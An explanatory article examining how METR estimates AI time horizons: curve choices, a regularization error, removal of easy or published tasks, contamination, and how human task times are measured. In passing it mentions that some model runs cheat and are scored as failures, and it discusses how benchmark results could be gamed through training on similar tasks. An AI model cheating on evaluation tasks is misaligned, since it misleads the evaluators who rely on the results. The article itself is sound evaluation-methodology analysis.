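METR multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure. The idea came from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, though METR says it didn't consider the exact figure carefully. In its 2025 study of other benchmarks, METR had instead set a minimum success rate for multiple-choice questions to allow for lucky guesses.

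A variant of the ceiling also accounts for correlation between runs on the same task. If a model misreads one confusing instruction, it may fail all six runs for the same reason. The standard fit counts these as six independent unexpected failures, while the variant treats them as partly the same failure.

**Thicker tails.** The Cauchy curve replaces the logistic function with

f(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x) / π

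Both functions give 50% at x = 0 and reach 80% at almost the same point, just under x = 1.4. But at x = 10, the logistic gives 99.995% and the Cauchy curve only 96.8%. A failure on a very easy task is much less surprising under the Cauchy curve, so the fit doesn't have to flatten as much to accommodate it.

**Least squares** replaces the standard penalty with the squared gap between the predicted and observed success rates. The squared gap is at most 1, however unexpected the failure.

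Some methods don't assume a fixed shape for the curve relating success to task length. The simplest takes a rolling average of success on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Others fit short sections of the curve to tasks of similar length, and some also require the fitted success rate to fall as tasks get longer.

The remaining alternative comes from survival analysis, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machine parts last. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which can be written as

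success probability = exp( −(λt)^κ )

Here λ is a basic failure rate and κ determines how that rate changes during a task. If κ is 1, the model is as likely to fail in the sixtieth minute as in the first. If κ is below 1, the risk declines as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This suggests that a person who gets through the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later, while models go on making errors for longer. The comparison is tentative because the human failures in METR's data include attempts that people gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

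For Opus 4.6, the choice of curve changes the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The table shows four of the fits, calculated from figures METR gives in a separate test of errors in the human times.

| Curve | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
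| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |

The ceiling makes surprisingly little difference, probably because Opus 4.6's troublesome failures are on tasks of a few minutes and are more common than the 1 in 200 that the ceiling allows. The shared slope has a much larger effect. It gives an estimate of 8.4 hours, close to the 9 hours that METR got by erasing the failures.

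Across the reasonable alternatives, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. These changes are generally within METR's confidence intervals, but the changes to the 50% horizon are mostly in the same direction, so they look more like a bias than extra noise.

### Which curve predicts best

METR compared the curves by how well they predicted held-out results. For each model and task family, it fitted the model's curve without that family, predicted the model's results on it, and scored the predictions by squared error and by likelihood. Leaving out whole families is a stricter test than leaving out single tasks, because it also removes similar tasks from the fit.

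The shared slope beat every alternative on both measures, including separate slopes. The standard logistic, the version with a ceiling, the Weibull and one of the free-form curves came next, and all did about equally well. METR had first tried moving each model's slope partway towards the average. The predictions kept improving as it moved the slopes closer together, until they were all equal, so the apparent differences between models' slopes seem to be mostly noise.

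This is a good reason to prefer 8.4 hours to 12 as an estimate for Opus 4.6, but it isn't conclusive. The test can't cover predictions for tasks longer than those in the suite. It also averages over all the models, and a shared slope can predict well on average but be wrong for a model that really has an unusual mix of strengths.

Slopes may also be changing over time. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, an analyst found that the fitted slopes had been moving towards the human value. If that trend is real, using one slope for every model would hide it. But the evidence is weak. Across companies, the trend became statistically significant only when the analyst added Claude Opus 4.5, and the slopes are so noisy that the analyst prefers to extrapolate the time horizon itself.

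There is also too little data to determine how success rates behave on very easy tasks. When Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves separately for 14 language models, each curve fitted better for seven. The two curves give nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but at around 99.9% the Weibull horizon is shorter by a factor of ten or more. Hamilton estimates that detecting such small differences in failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has about 230.

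### The regularization error

METR's own software had also been flattening the curves. Until 3 March 2026, the fit didn't simply look for the horizon and slope that made the results most likely. For each model, it maximised

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call the extra term regularization. It penalises large values of the slope β, which can be useful when there is little data, because it stops a fit from becoming extreme. But there was no good reason to pull METR's slopes towards zero, since a slope of zero would mean that a model does equally well on tasks of five seconds and five days.

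As in the invented example, the effect depended on the model's strength. The flatter curves tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. The 80% horizons generally fell for both.

The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR had added Opus 4.6 to its results page eleven days earlier. The current code still contains the term, but C is set to 100,000, so the term has no practical effect.

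Kwa and colleagues had tested this setting in 2025 and found that it hardly affected the growth trend. That check was reasonable at the time because the best models were still well inside the range of the tasks. By 2026, the models had reached the edge of that range, where the slope affects the headline score much more. A check on an exclusion rule can go out of date in the same way, so an evaluator needs to repeat it for each new leading model.

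### Growth without the short tasks

Dropping SWAA barely changes a recent model's horizon, but it changes what an evaluator can say about growth, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 no longer have usable horizons. Kwa and colleagues compared two trends:

| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, models from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Without SWAA, models from 2023 to 2025 | 172 days | 4.4 times |

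The difference is within the margin of error, since the 95% interval for the longer trend runs from 166 to 240 days and so includes 172. Kwa and colleagues also extended the shorter trend backwards and found that it roughly matched the older models' horizons. This is reassuring about SWAA, because a badly designed set of easy tasks could have put those models far off the line.

The comparison changes both the tasks and the period, and the period probably accounts for most of the difference, so the 20% faster growth can't be attributed to deleting SWAA alone. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports doubling times on the original suite, with SWAA included and some newer models added, of 196 days for the whole period and 165 days for models since 2023. Growth therefore looks faster in the later period even with the easy tasks included. On the new suite, the doubling time is 131 days since 2023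 and 89 days since 2024. Those January figures predate the regularization fix, which should slow the trend slightly because the error had raised the strongest models' horizons and lowered the weakest ones'.

Removing the short tasks can shift a forecast much more when few other tasks remain. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* repeats METR's analysis with only the HCAST tasks that METR had kept fully private, which also removes the short SWAA tasks. This moved the predicted date for AI systems to handle month-long tasks to mid-2039. Restoring SWAA moved the date to mid-2030, about half a year later than with the full data.

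A METR researcher explained in reply why the first result was so unstable. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were left, which makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide. Losing the models before GPT-4 also cuts the period to a third, which triples the error on the trend, for a combined factor of 6.9. When the researcher made the same cut and used the 2024–2025 trend, the 80% interval for the date ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. For some resampled data, the fitted curve even showed models doing better on longer tasks.

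### Whether failures on easy work should count

The best argument for setting easy tasks aside is that they measure something different from longer tasks. SWAA tasks are single questions, and METR gives them to models with a simple prompt instead of the usual scaffold. Whether a model picks the right file from a list of four is weak evidence of whether it can carry out a project. The METR researcher who defended keeping SWAA acknowledged that Claude had written many of the tasks.

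The human times for short HCAST tasks are also doubtful. In recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, people attempting 5- to 15-minute tasks spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Some of these tasks may therefore be easier or harder for a model than their length suggests.

A model can also fail an easy task because of an accident of wording. In one task, people took 24 minutes to find a fact in a collection of files, and o1 succeeded only 34% of the time. The prompt referred to the "AR report", which appeared in the file as the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase from the prompt, found nothing and guessed. When METR removed that name from the prompt and scrambled the file names, people took more than twice as long, but o1's success rate rose to 50%.

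Careless searching is a real weakness, since slightly wrong file names are common in the work an employer would give a model. Kwa and colleagues found a starker case among the issues in METR's own code repository. One issue required adding simple comments to ten Python files. A maintainer did this in under five minutes, but the models failed every time in about 30 runs. Deleting tasks like this would remove information that an employer needs before leaving a model unsupervised.

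Even here, whether the task counts as easy depends on whose time is measured. A contractor who didn't know the repository spent 93 minutes on the same comments. On METR's usual scale, the task would be about an hour and a half long, and the models' failures would be unremarkable.

Survival analysis also gives some support to taking early failures seriously. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed that a model's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, but after seeing Hamilton's results he accepted that it probably declines as the task goes on. A declining risk implies lower success rates on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon than a constant risk would, and higher rates on longer ones.

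If early failures are real, an evaluator who deletes easy tasks loses the data needed to measure high reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and one broken task could badly distort the result. SWAA alone is too small, because even if a model passed all 396 of its SWAA runs and the runs were independent, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.8%.

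On balance, the case for keeping the easy tasks is stronger. Removing SWAA has almost no benefit for recent models and makes the long-run trend impossible to measure, and removing the easy HCAST tasks would hide real mistakes. The perverse result for Opus 4.6 occurs because those mistakes determine its predicted success on day-long tasks, and a shared slope largely prevents that without discarding any runs. An evaluator can then read the failed transcripts to find out whether the model or the test caused each failure, and publish the success rate on tasks under 15 minutes separately.

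## Re-analyses that remove task families or published tasks

In the same March 2026 re-analysis, METR refitted the curves without published tasks. A model may have seen these tasks in its training data (contamination), and a model that has memorized a solution can pass a long task without being able to do the work.

The instructions and solutions are public for 1 of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all 5 RE-Bench tasks. Removing these 34 tasks left 194 of the 228. The 50% horizons generally moved by no more than 5% to 10%, some up and some down, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

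Giving all models the same slope largely fixed the problem with easy tasks, but it doesn't fix this one. METR lists private-only results for several curves after correcting for errors in the human times. Undoing that correction gives these horizons for Opus 4.6:

| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.2 hours | −40% |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.0 hours | −38% |
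| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 7.5 hours | −33% |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 5.8 hours | −31% |

With a shared slope and only private tasks, the horizon is less than half the published figure. The 80% horizon on the standard curve also falls, from about 70 minutes to 51. METR found that removing the published tasks generally changed 80% horizons more than 50% horizons, and lowered them for many recent models.

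Removing published tasks can also change comparisons between models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader. If removing published tasks changed GPT-5.2's horizon by at most 10%, as METR found for most models, Opus 4.6's lead on private tasks is only about 10% to 33%.

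The private-only test kept 85% of the tasks, yet the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, which means that the estimate relies heavily on a few tasks. The lower figure is still inside METR's 95% interval, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours, but that interval shows how far the horizon might move with a fresh sample of tasks.

### The tasks behind the drop

To find them, METR compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the published tasks. Opus 4.5 had already passed every run on 28 of the 34. These are the other six:

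| Published task | Task set | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which does worse | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Chat reinforcement learning | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Rust programming contests | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Fix embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

All but one of the improvements are on RE-Bench, where every task counts as eight hours long. At that length, Opus 4.6's curve predicts a success rate of about 56%, but the model passed nearly every run. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, so its curve predicts roughly 40% on eight-hour tasks. It averaged 40% on the five RE-Bench tasks, including the one it always passed. Removing RE-Bench therefore removes results that were much better than predicted for Opus 4.6 but close to the prediction for Opus 4.5, which explains why only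 Opus 4.6's horizon fell so much.

The table slightly exaggerates the improvement because it leaves out the tasks Opus 4.5 always passed, on which Opus 4.6 could not do better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page of pass rates based on METR's run logs, covers all seven of the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of its runs, Opus 4.5 62% and Opus 4.6 97%. Opus 4.6's gain is still large, but Opus 4.5 had already improved on Sonnet 4.5.

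### Memory, skill or practice

If Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench solutions, the lower figure would be the better estimate. METR asked Anthropic, which said it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also ran some simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised information about RE-Bench. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors had explained that METR keeps the RE-Bench solutions in compressed files so that web scrapers are less likely to pick them up.

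This evidence makes simple memorisation unlikely, though it doesn't rule it out. The denial comes from the company whose model did well, and a simple check could miss partial memorisation. But Opus 4.5 probably had a similar chance to see the tasks, and it failed most of its runs on four of the five tasks, or half in the best case.

METR thinks the results look legitimate. RE-Bench tasks ask the solver to improve a measurable result, such as a program's speed or a model's accuracy, and Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at this kind of work. METR points to similar results in Anthropic's tests of AI research tasks. If METR is right, deleting RE-Bench makes Opus 4.6 look worse than it is, because it removes 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks, all of a kind the model does well.

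The model may also have practised on similar tasks without seeing these ones. In its post on the limits of time horizons, METR notes that developers can train models on any automatically graded task, using reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the topics of HCAST tasks are public, so a company could buy practice problems on the same topics. It could do this simply because customers want models that are good at machine learning, without meaning to raise its models' time horizons.

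Anthropic's denial doesn't cover practice on similar problems, and a memory check wouldn't detect it. Such practice can produce a real skill, so it isn't a good reason to delete the runs, but it does make success on RE-Bench weaker evidence about other eight-hour tasks. New private optimisation tasks would help separate memorisation from skill, and new private tasks of other kinds would show how far the skill extends.

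METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. It calls private-only scoring reasonable, so it published both figures.

### How much weight RE-Bench carries

How well METR's family weighting limits the influence of similar tasks depends on how METR divides tasks into families. Its labels put the family before a slash and the task after, as in symbolic_regression/level_2. Each of the four RE-Bench tasks in the table has its own family name, as in ai_rd_fix_embedding/main and ai_rd_small_scaling_law/main, and the fifth presumably does too.

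The five RE-Bench tasks therefore have a combined weight of 5, more than a family of 16 HCAST tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, counts 79 families in the current suite. Five are SWAA families, so if RE-Bench has another five, HCAST has 69. No matter how METR divides the 157 HCAST tasks among those 69 families, the weights of the whole suite add up to at most about 127. RE-Bench would therefore have at least 3.9% of the total weight, although it has 2.2% of the tasks.

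RE-Bench could reasonably be treated as a single family, because its tasks are all long machine-learning problems and Opus 4.6 improved on four of them at once. Each task would then have a weight of 0.45, and the five together would have 2.2. The confidence interval would probably widen, because more than a third of the bootstrap rounds would leave out RE-Bench entirely.

Deleting published tasks also affects small families more than large ones. If a family of four loses one task, the weight of each remaining task rises from 0.50 to 0.58, provided the evaluator recalculates the weights, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* did for each set of tasks it analysed. The family loses a quarter of its tasks but only 13% of its total weight, whereas a family with a single task loses all of its weight when that task is deleted.

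METR also weighted every task equally, which changed the time horizons by less than 10%. Equal weighting cuts RE-Bench's share of the total to 2.2%, but it also gives full weight to every task in the largest families, so the two effects may partly cancel out. For Opus 4.6, at least, including or removing the RE-Bench tasks matters much more than the weighting formula.

### Which tasks are private

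METR's private-only test removed tasks whose instructions and solutions are both public. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* describes HCAST's more detailed set of labels. A task is "fully private" only if, as far as METR knows, nobody else has seen or used it. Other labels cover problems online without a solution, problems online with one, and problems whose published solutions a model could easily memorise.

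Even the strictest label is uncertain. Someone who wrote one of the HCAST tasks pointed out in those notes that METR could not have known whether the same idea, or its solution, had also appeared elsewhere.

The contributor's unstable forecast relied on the 32 HCAST tasks with that label. One of the METR paper's authors replied that METR had wanted more private tasks but hadn't had time to build them, and had already spent over $150,000 on human attempts. The author added that, with so few tasks, it was hard to tell whether longer tasks were harder at all among those under an hour.

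Small numbers may not be the whole explanation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time humans take to complete it. They found almost no change between about 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If difficulty is flat over part of the range, a small subset of tasks could easily produce a curve that slopes the wrong way.

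In *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, Witkin argues that contamination affects much more of the suite than METR's test implies. About 34% of HCAST's tasks (64) have public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite to their privacy labels. Eleven had public solutions and another ten had public problems, so Witkin concluded that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the suite carried some risk of contamination.

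That estimate is rough because families differ in size and the other 11 families might have different labels. A model also may not have learned a solution that is public.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the full HCAST collection has 189 tasks, and 157 are in the current suite. Even if all 32 unused tasks were among the 64 with public solutions, the suite would still contain 32 tasks with public solutions. METR counts only 28. Unless revisions to the tasks explain the difference, METR is using a narrower definition, and the "private" set in its private-only test probably still includes some tasks whose solutions are online.

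The test is also poor at finding contamination on easy tasks. Opus 4.5 passed every run on most of the published tasks. Removing passes that the curve already predicts barely changes the fit, as METR found when it dropped SWAA. The changes for most models would therefore be similarly small whether those passes came from memory or skill. A better check would compare each model's success on public and private tasks of similar length and subject.

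Some readers replied to Witkin that the growth trend matters more than the exact number of hours. Witkin answers that contamination can distort the trend too, because it affects some tasks more than others. The HCAST contributor adds that newer models' training data can only contain more of the benchmark than older models' data did. That is plausible, but METR's finding that most horizons barely changed suggests that the 34 published tasks, at least, don't account for most of the growth.

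### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In 2025, the best models had time horizons between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks of that length in the original suite, so passing one or two more could raise a model's horizon noticeably.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours and none on tasks of two to four hours, which helps explain why its horizon was only 59 minutes. The two-to-four-hour group had just six tasks, mostly capture-the-flag contests, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. According to the post, Anthropic may have been cautious about training Claude on hacking because of the danger of misuse, which would mean that the low horizon partly reflects a safety decision about one subject.

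Chance could explain the result, though. METR's curve gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a 26% chance of success on tasks of just under three hours. A model with a 26% chance of being able to do each task would fail all six about one time in six, and more often if the tasks test similar skills, because a model that fails one will tend to fail the others.

One way to test the suspicion would be to refit the curves without the security tasks. If the suspicion is right, Claude's horizon should rise relative to those of models whose developers did train on hacking. But almost no tasks two to four hours long would remain, so the result would be very uncertain.

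Several replies defended the long-run trend. A METR employee said the trend arises because task lengths span a wide range and models' scores rise steadily, and that it doesn't depend on the logistic curve. Another reader estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length and got wider intervals but a similar trend. One of the METR paper's authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people overinterpret time horizons.

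These replies are convincing about growth over several years, because a twofold error hardly matters when horizons have grown by a factor of thousands. They give little support to a claim that one new model is 20% better than another.

### Leaving out whole subjects

The exclusions described so far were all within METR's suite of software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR also estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks in other subjects. Because a time horizon doesn't make sense for every benchmark, METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope β below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at METR's usual slope of about 0.6.

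Very flat slopes make the horizon unstable. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 56%, its horizon grows by a third at a slope of 0.6 but nearly doubles at 0.25. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 0.25 would also have an 80% horizon of about 77 seconds.

Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, shows what happens without the rule. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for those between 30 and 60 minutes. Extending this trend gives the model a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than the videos in the comparison. This horizon is a poor measure of ability, because a question about a long video can be simple, and a person can skip to the relevant part. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another video benchmark, CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed to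 answer. Even the length of those parts had no clear relationship with success.

On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs, even though price should be a reasonable guide to how long a job takes. METR therefore advises against calculating a horizon in dollars for this benchmark. METR's later post on limits still had no explanation for why price and success were unrelated.

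The rule is sensible, but it can remove a benchmark because models have become good at it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the strongest models do nearly as well on long questions as on short ones, so their slopes are flatter. METR left out a few individual results for this reason. An evaluator who applies the rule should also report the percentage scores, or readers might mistake a nearly solved benchmark for one where task length never mattered.

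METR calculated much shorter horizons for OSWorld and WebArena, which test whether a model can operate ordinary programs or websites visually. These horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software, mathematics and science, though they were growing at similar rates. OSWorld's creators found that 75% of the failures they examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. METR thought poor tools might be part of the problem, but this may not explain the low WebArena scores.

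With a gap this large, the mix of subjects can change the headline score more than almost any other choice. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes on software tasks and one-fiftieth of that on visual tasks, with a slope of 0.6 on both. Its average success rate falls to 50% at about 47 minutes if a tenth of the tasks at every length are visual, and at 8.5 minutes if half are. METR's suite has almost no visual tasks, so its time horizon is best read as a result for software and research work.

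### Messy work

Software work is also often less tidy than METR's tasks. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks. METR rated its longer tasks on sixteen features that make work messy, such as limited resources, changing conditions or the risk that a single mistake ruins the result.

No model in the 2025 paper passed more than 30% of its attempts on the messier half of the tasks that take people at least a minute. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result, because the messier tasks are closer to programmers' work.

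That figure would have been useful to publish prominently, but it doesn't isolate the effect of messiness. If messy tasks also tend to be longer, some of the low success rate comes from their length. Separating the two would require comparing messy and tidy tasks of the same length, and according to METR's post on limits, the suite is too small for some analyses of this kind. The 30% figure is also old, as the strongest model in the 2025 paper had a horizon of about an hour.

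Even the messier half of the tasks is fairly tidy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Removing the tidiest tasks can't show how models perform on work that would score 12, because the suite contains no such work.

The scoring method also leaves out some of the messiness of real work. METR's tasks must have answers that a computer can check, but an employer might also care whether the code is readable or fits the rest of a project. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the results as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

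### The enlarged suite of January 2026

METR's move to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite shows how much horizons can change when an evaluator adds and repairs tasks as well as deleting them. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
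| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, a small change compared with its uncertainty. GPT-5's horizon rose much more, so Opus 4.5's lead over it shrank from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5. The new long tasks also made the estimate for Opus 4.5 more precise, lowering the top of its confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

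METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, from its own Vivaria system to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AI Security Institute. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect, so the new tasks probably account for all of its increase. The horizon for o3 was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, which suggests that the software change hid part of the effect of the new tasks. But on the new suite, o3's horizons with the two systems were almost identical, at 116 and 119 minutes, so the earlier gap may have been partly chance. METR concluded that the software had a relatively small effect overall.

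The rest of the change comes from the tasks and from random variation between runs. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Most were tasks that weren't ready for the original paper and later passed METR's quality checks. In its post on limits, METR says it mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. This keeps the benchmark useful, but developers' recent progress then influences which tasks the next models face.

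In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR already described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of the tasks. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

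## Human trials and the choice of which attempts count

METR bases the lengths of its tasks on people's attempts, which it filters differently from models' runs. If a model fails a task in all six runs, METR counts six failures, but it leaves out a person's failed attempt when it calculates the task's length.

For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues had about 460 human attempts at the HCAST tasks and used 286 of them. Most of the others presumably failed, but some broke the rules, for example by using forbidden AI tools. METR recorded participants' screens and audio so that reviewers could catch this. METR counts a model's cheating run as a failure but discards a person's. This difference doesn't affect estimates of task length, because failed human attempts are excluded from those too.

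### Counting only the successes

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for using only successful attempts. First, they would need many more attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with the time people spend on it. Second, many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or something interrupted them.

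This rule makes sense for someone who quits after ten minutes, but less so for someone who works all day and runs out of ideas, since models get stuck too. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it makes tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what models can do. They are less confident in the lengths of long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeed.

In an invented example, five people attempt a task with an 8-hour limit. Three finish, in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours. The other two run out of time, but would have finished in 12 and 24 hours. The geometric mean is 3 hours for the three successes and 6 hours for all five times. If counting only successes halved the estimated length of every task in the suite, it would also halve every model's time horizon.

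An evaluator wouldn't know the 12-hour and 24-hour times, but could still use the median, which is 4.5 hours no matter how long the two slowest people would have taken. The median works when more than half of the people finish. Survival analysis can use unfinished attempts more generally, by treating each one as a finishing time of at least the hours worked.

Both methods assume that the people who stopped were slow. If two of the five had quit after ten minutes to do something else, 3 hours would be the better estimate. An evaluator therefore needs to know why each person stopped. In its March 2026 re-analysis, METR said that accounting for failed human attempts was one of the reasonable changes it couldn't fit in.

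### People scored like a model

Kwa and colleagues also scored people the way they score models, counting failed attempts. METR's participants had a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task. On this measure, o3 had already passed them in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5 hours artificially low, largely because of how METR paid people.

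Witkin quotes the pay rates from METR's paper on HCAST. Participants earned $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who completed a task also received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it. The fastest person to complete it received a further bonus at the full hourly rate.

Suppose a participant on $80 an hour is stuck on a task that takes people 4 hours on average, so the bonus for completing it is $160. If she has a 20% chance of finishing in another 4 hours, staying is worth $8 an hour in expected bonus. A new task of the same length with a 60% chance of success is worth $24 an hour. Her hourly pay is the same either way, so she should switch. Kwa and colleagues say their scheme encouraged people to give up in this way or to make a quick guess.

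Witkin thinks the pay caused a different problem. Because METR paid by the hour and only the fastest person earned the speed bonus, most participants could earn more by working slowly, which would make METR's task lengths too long. But if other tasks were available, an hour of working slowly earned $80, while an hour on a new task earned $80 plus the chance of another bonus. Kwa and colleagues' account implies that participants had other tasks to move on to, though the 140 engineers attempted only about four each.

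Pay may not explain the whole gap between 8 hours and 1.5, because counting only successes also shortens the human horizon. Suppose everyone works hard and half of the participants finish a task within 8 hours. METR would set the task's length using only the times of those who finished. If finishing times vary as much as METR estimates, the geometric mean of those times is about 4.3 hours. So people would succeed half the time on what METR calls a 4.3-hour task, even though they had 8 hours to do it.

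### Different rules for RE-Bench and SWAA

RE-Bench doesn't exclude people who do badly. Kwa and colleagues set its pass mark at the average score of people who worked for about the full eight hours, so roughly half of them would fail if the scores were spread evenly around that average.

Eight-hour HCAST tasks set a different standard, because the curve fitted to METR's human attempts implies that people pass only about 29% of tasks that long. Passing half its runs therefore puts a model about level with the human participants on RE-Bench but well above them on eight-hour HCAST tasks. RE-Bench participants could also use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

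METR dropped any SWAA task that more than one person had failed, although each task had only three or four human attempts. This is a sensible way to find faulty tasks, because a five-second question that two skilled people get wrong may well be unclear. But it can also remove a fair task by chance. A task that people fail a tenth of the time has about a 5% chance of being removed after four attempts. People succeeded in 236 of the 249 SWAA attempts that METR reports, or 95%.

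METR also made sure that each task in the suite had been completed by a person at least once. Many of those people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, so METR left their attempts out of the human data. These attempts show that a task is possible but not how long it takes an outside professional.

Who makes the attempts can matter more than which attempts count. In METR's small test on its own code repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes and submitted code that still needed changes before METR could use it. A rule that counts only successful attempts might exclude that contractor's attempt.

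The models' results in this test were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held across METR's suite, the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who already knew the project. This conversion is rough because it relies on a handful of issues from one repository. Witkin adds that METR found its HCAST participants mainly through its employees' professional networks, so they may not represent software engineers in general.

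### Errors in the task lengths

People's times vary a lot even when they succeed. METR compared successful attempts at the same tasks and estimated that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length. If three successful times are averaged, 80% of the averages should be within a factor of about 1.8. Where METR's researchers estimated the length themselves, 80% of their estimates are within a factor of 4. METR's confidence intervals don't include any of this error, because each bootstrap round keeps the task lengths fixed.

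Random errors in the listed task times can still bias the results. The tasks with the longest listed times tend to be ones whose length METR overestimated, so a strong model gets too much credit for passing them. METR therefore expects its 50% horizons to be too high for the strongest models. It expects 80% horizons to be too low in general, because they are more sensitive to tasks that take longer than listed.

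This works against the effect of counting only successes, which makes long tasks look too short. For the longest tasks, the random errors probably matter more. Most of those tasks have no measured human times, so the success-only rule can affect them only indirectly, when METR's researchers base their estimates on similar tasks that people completed.

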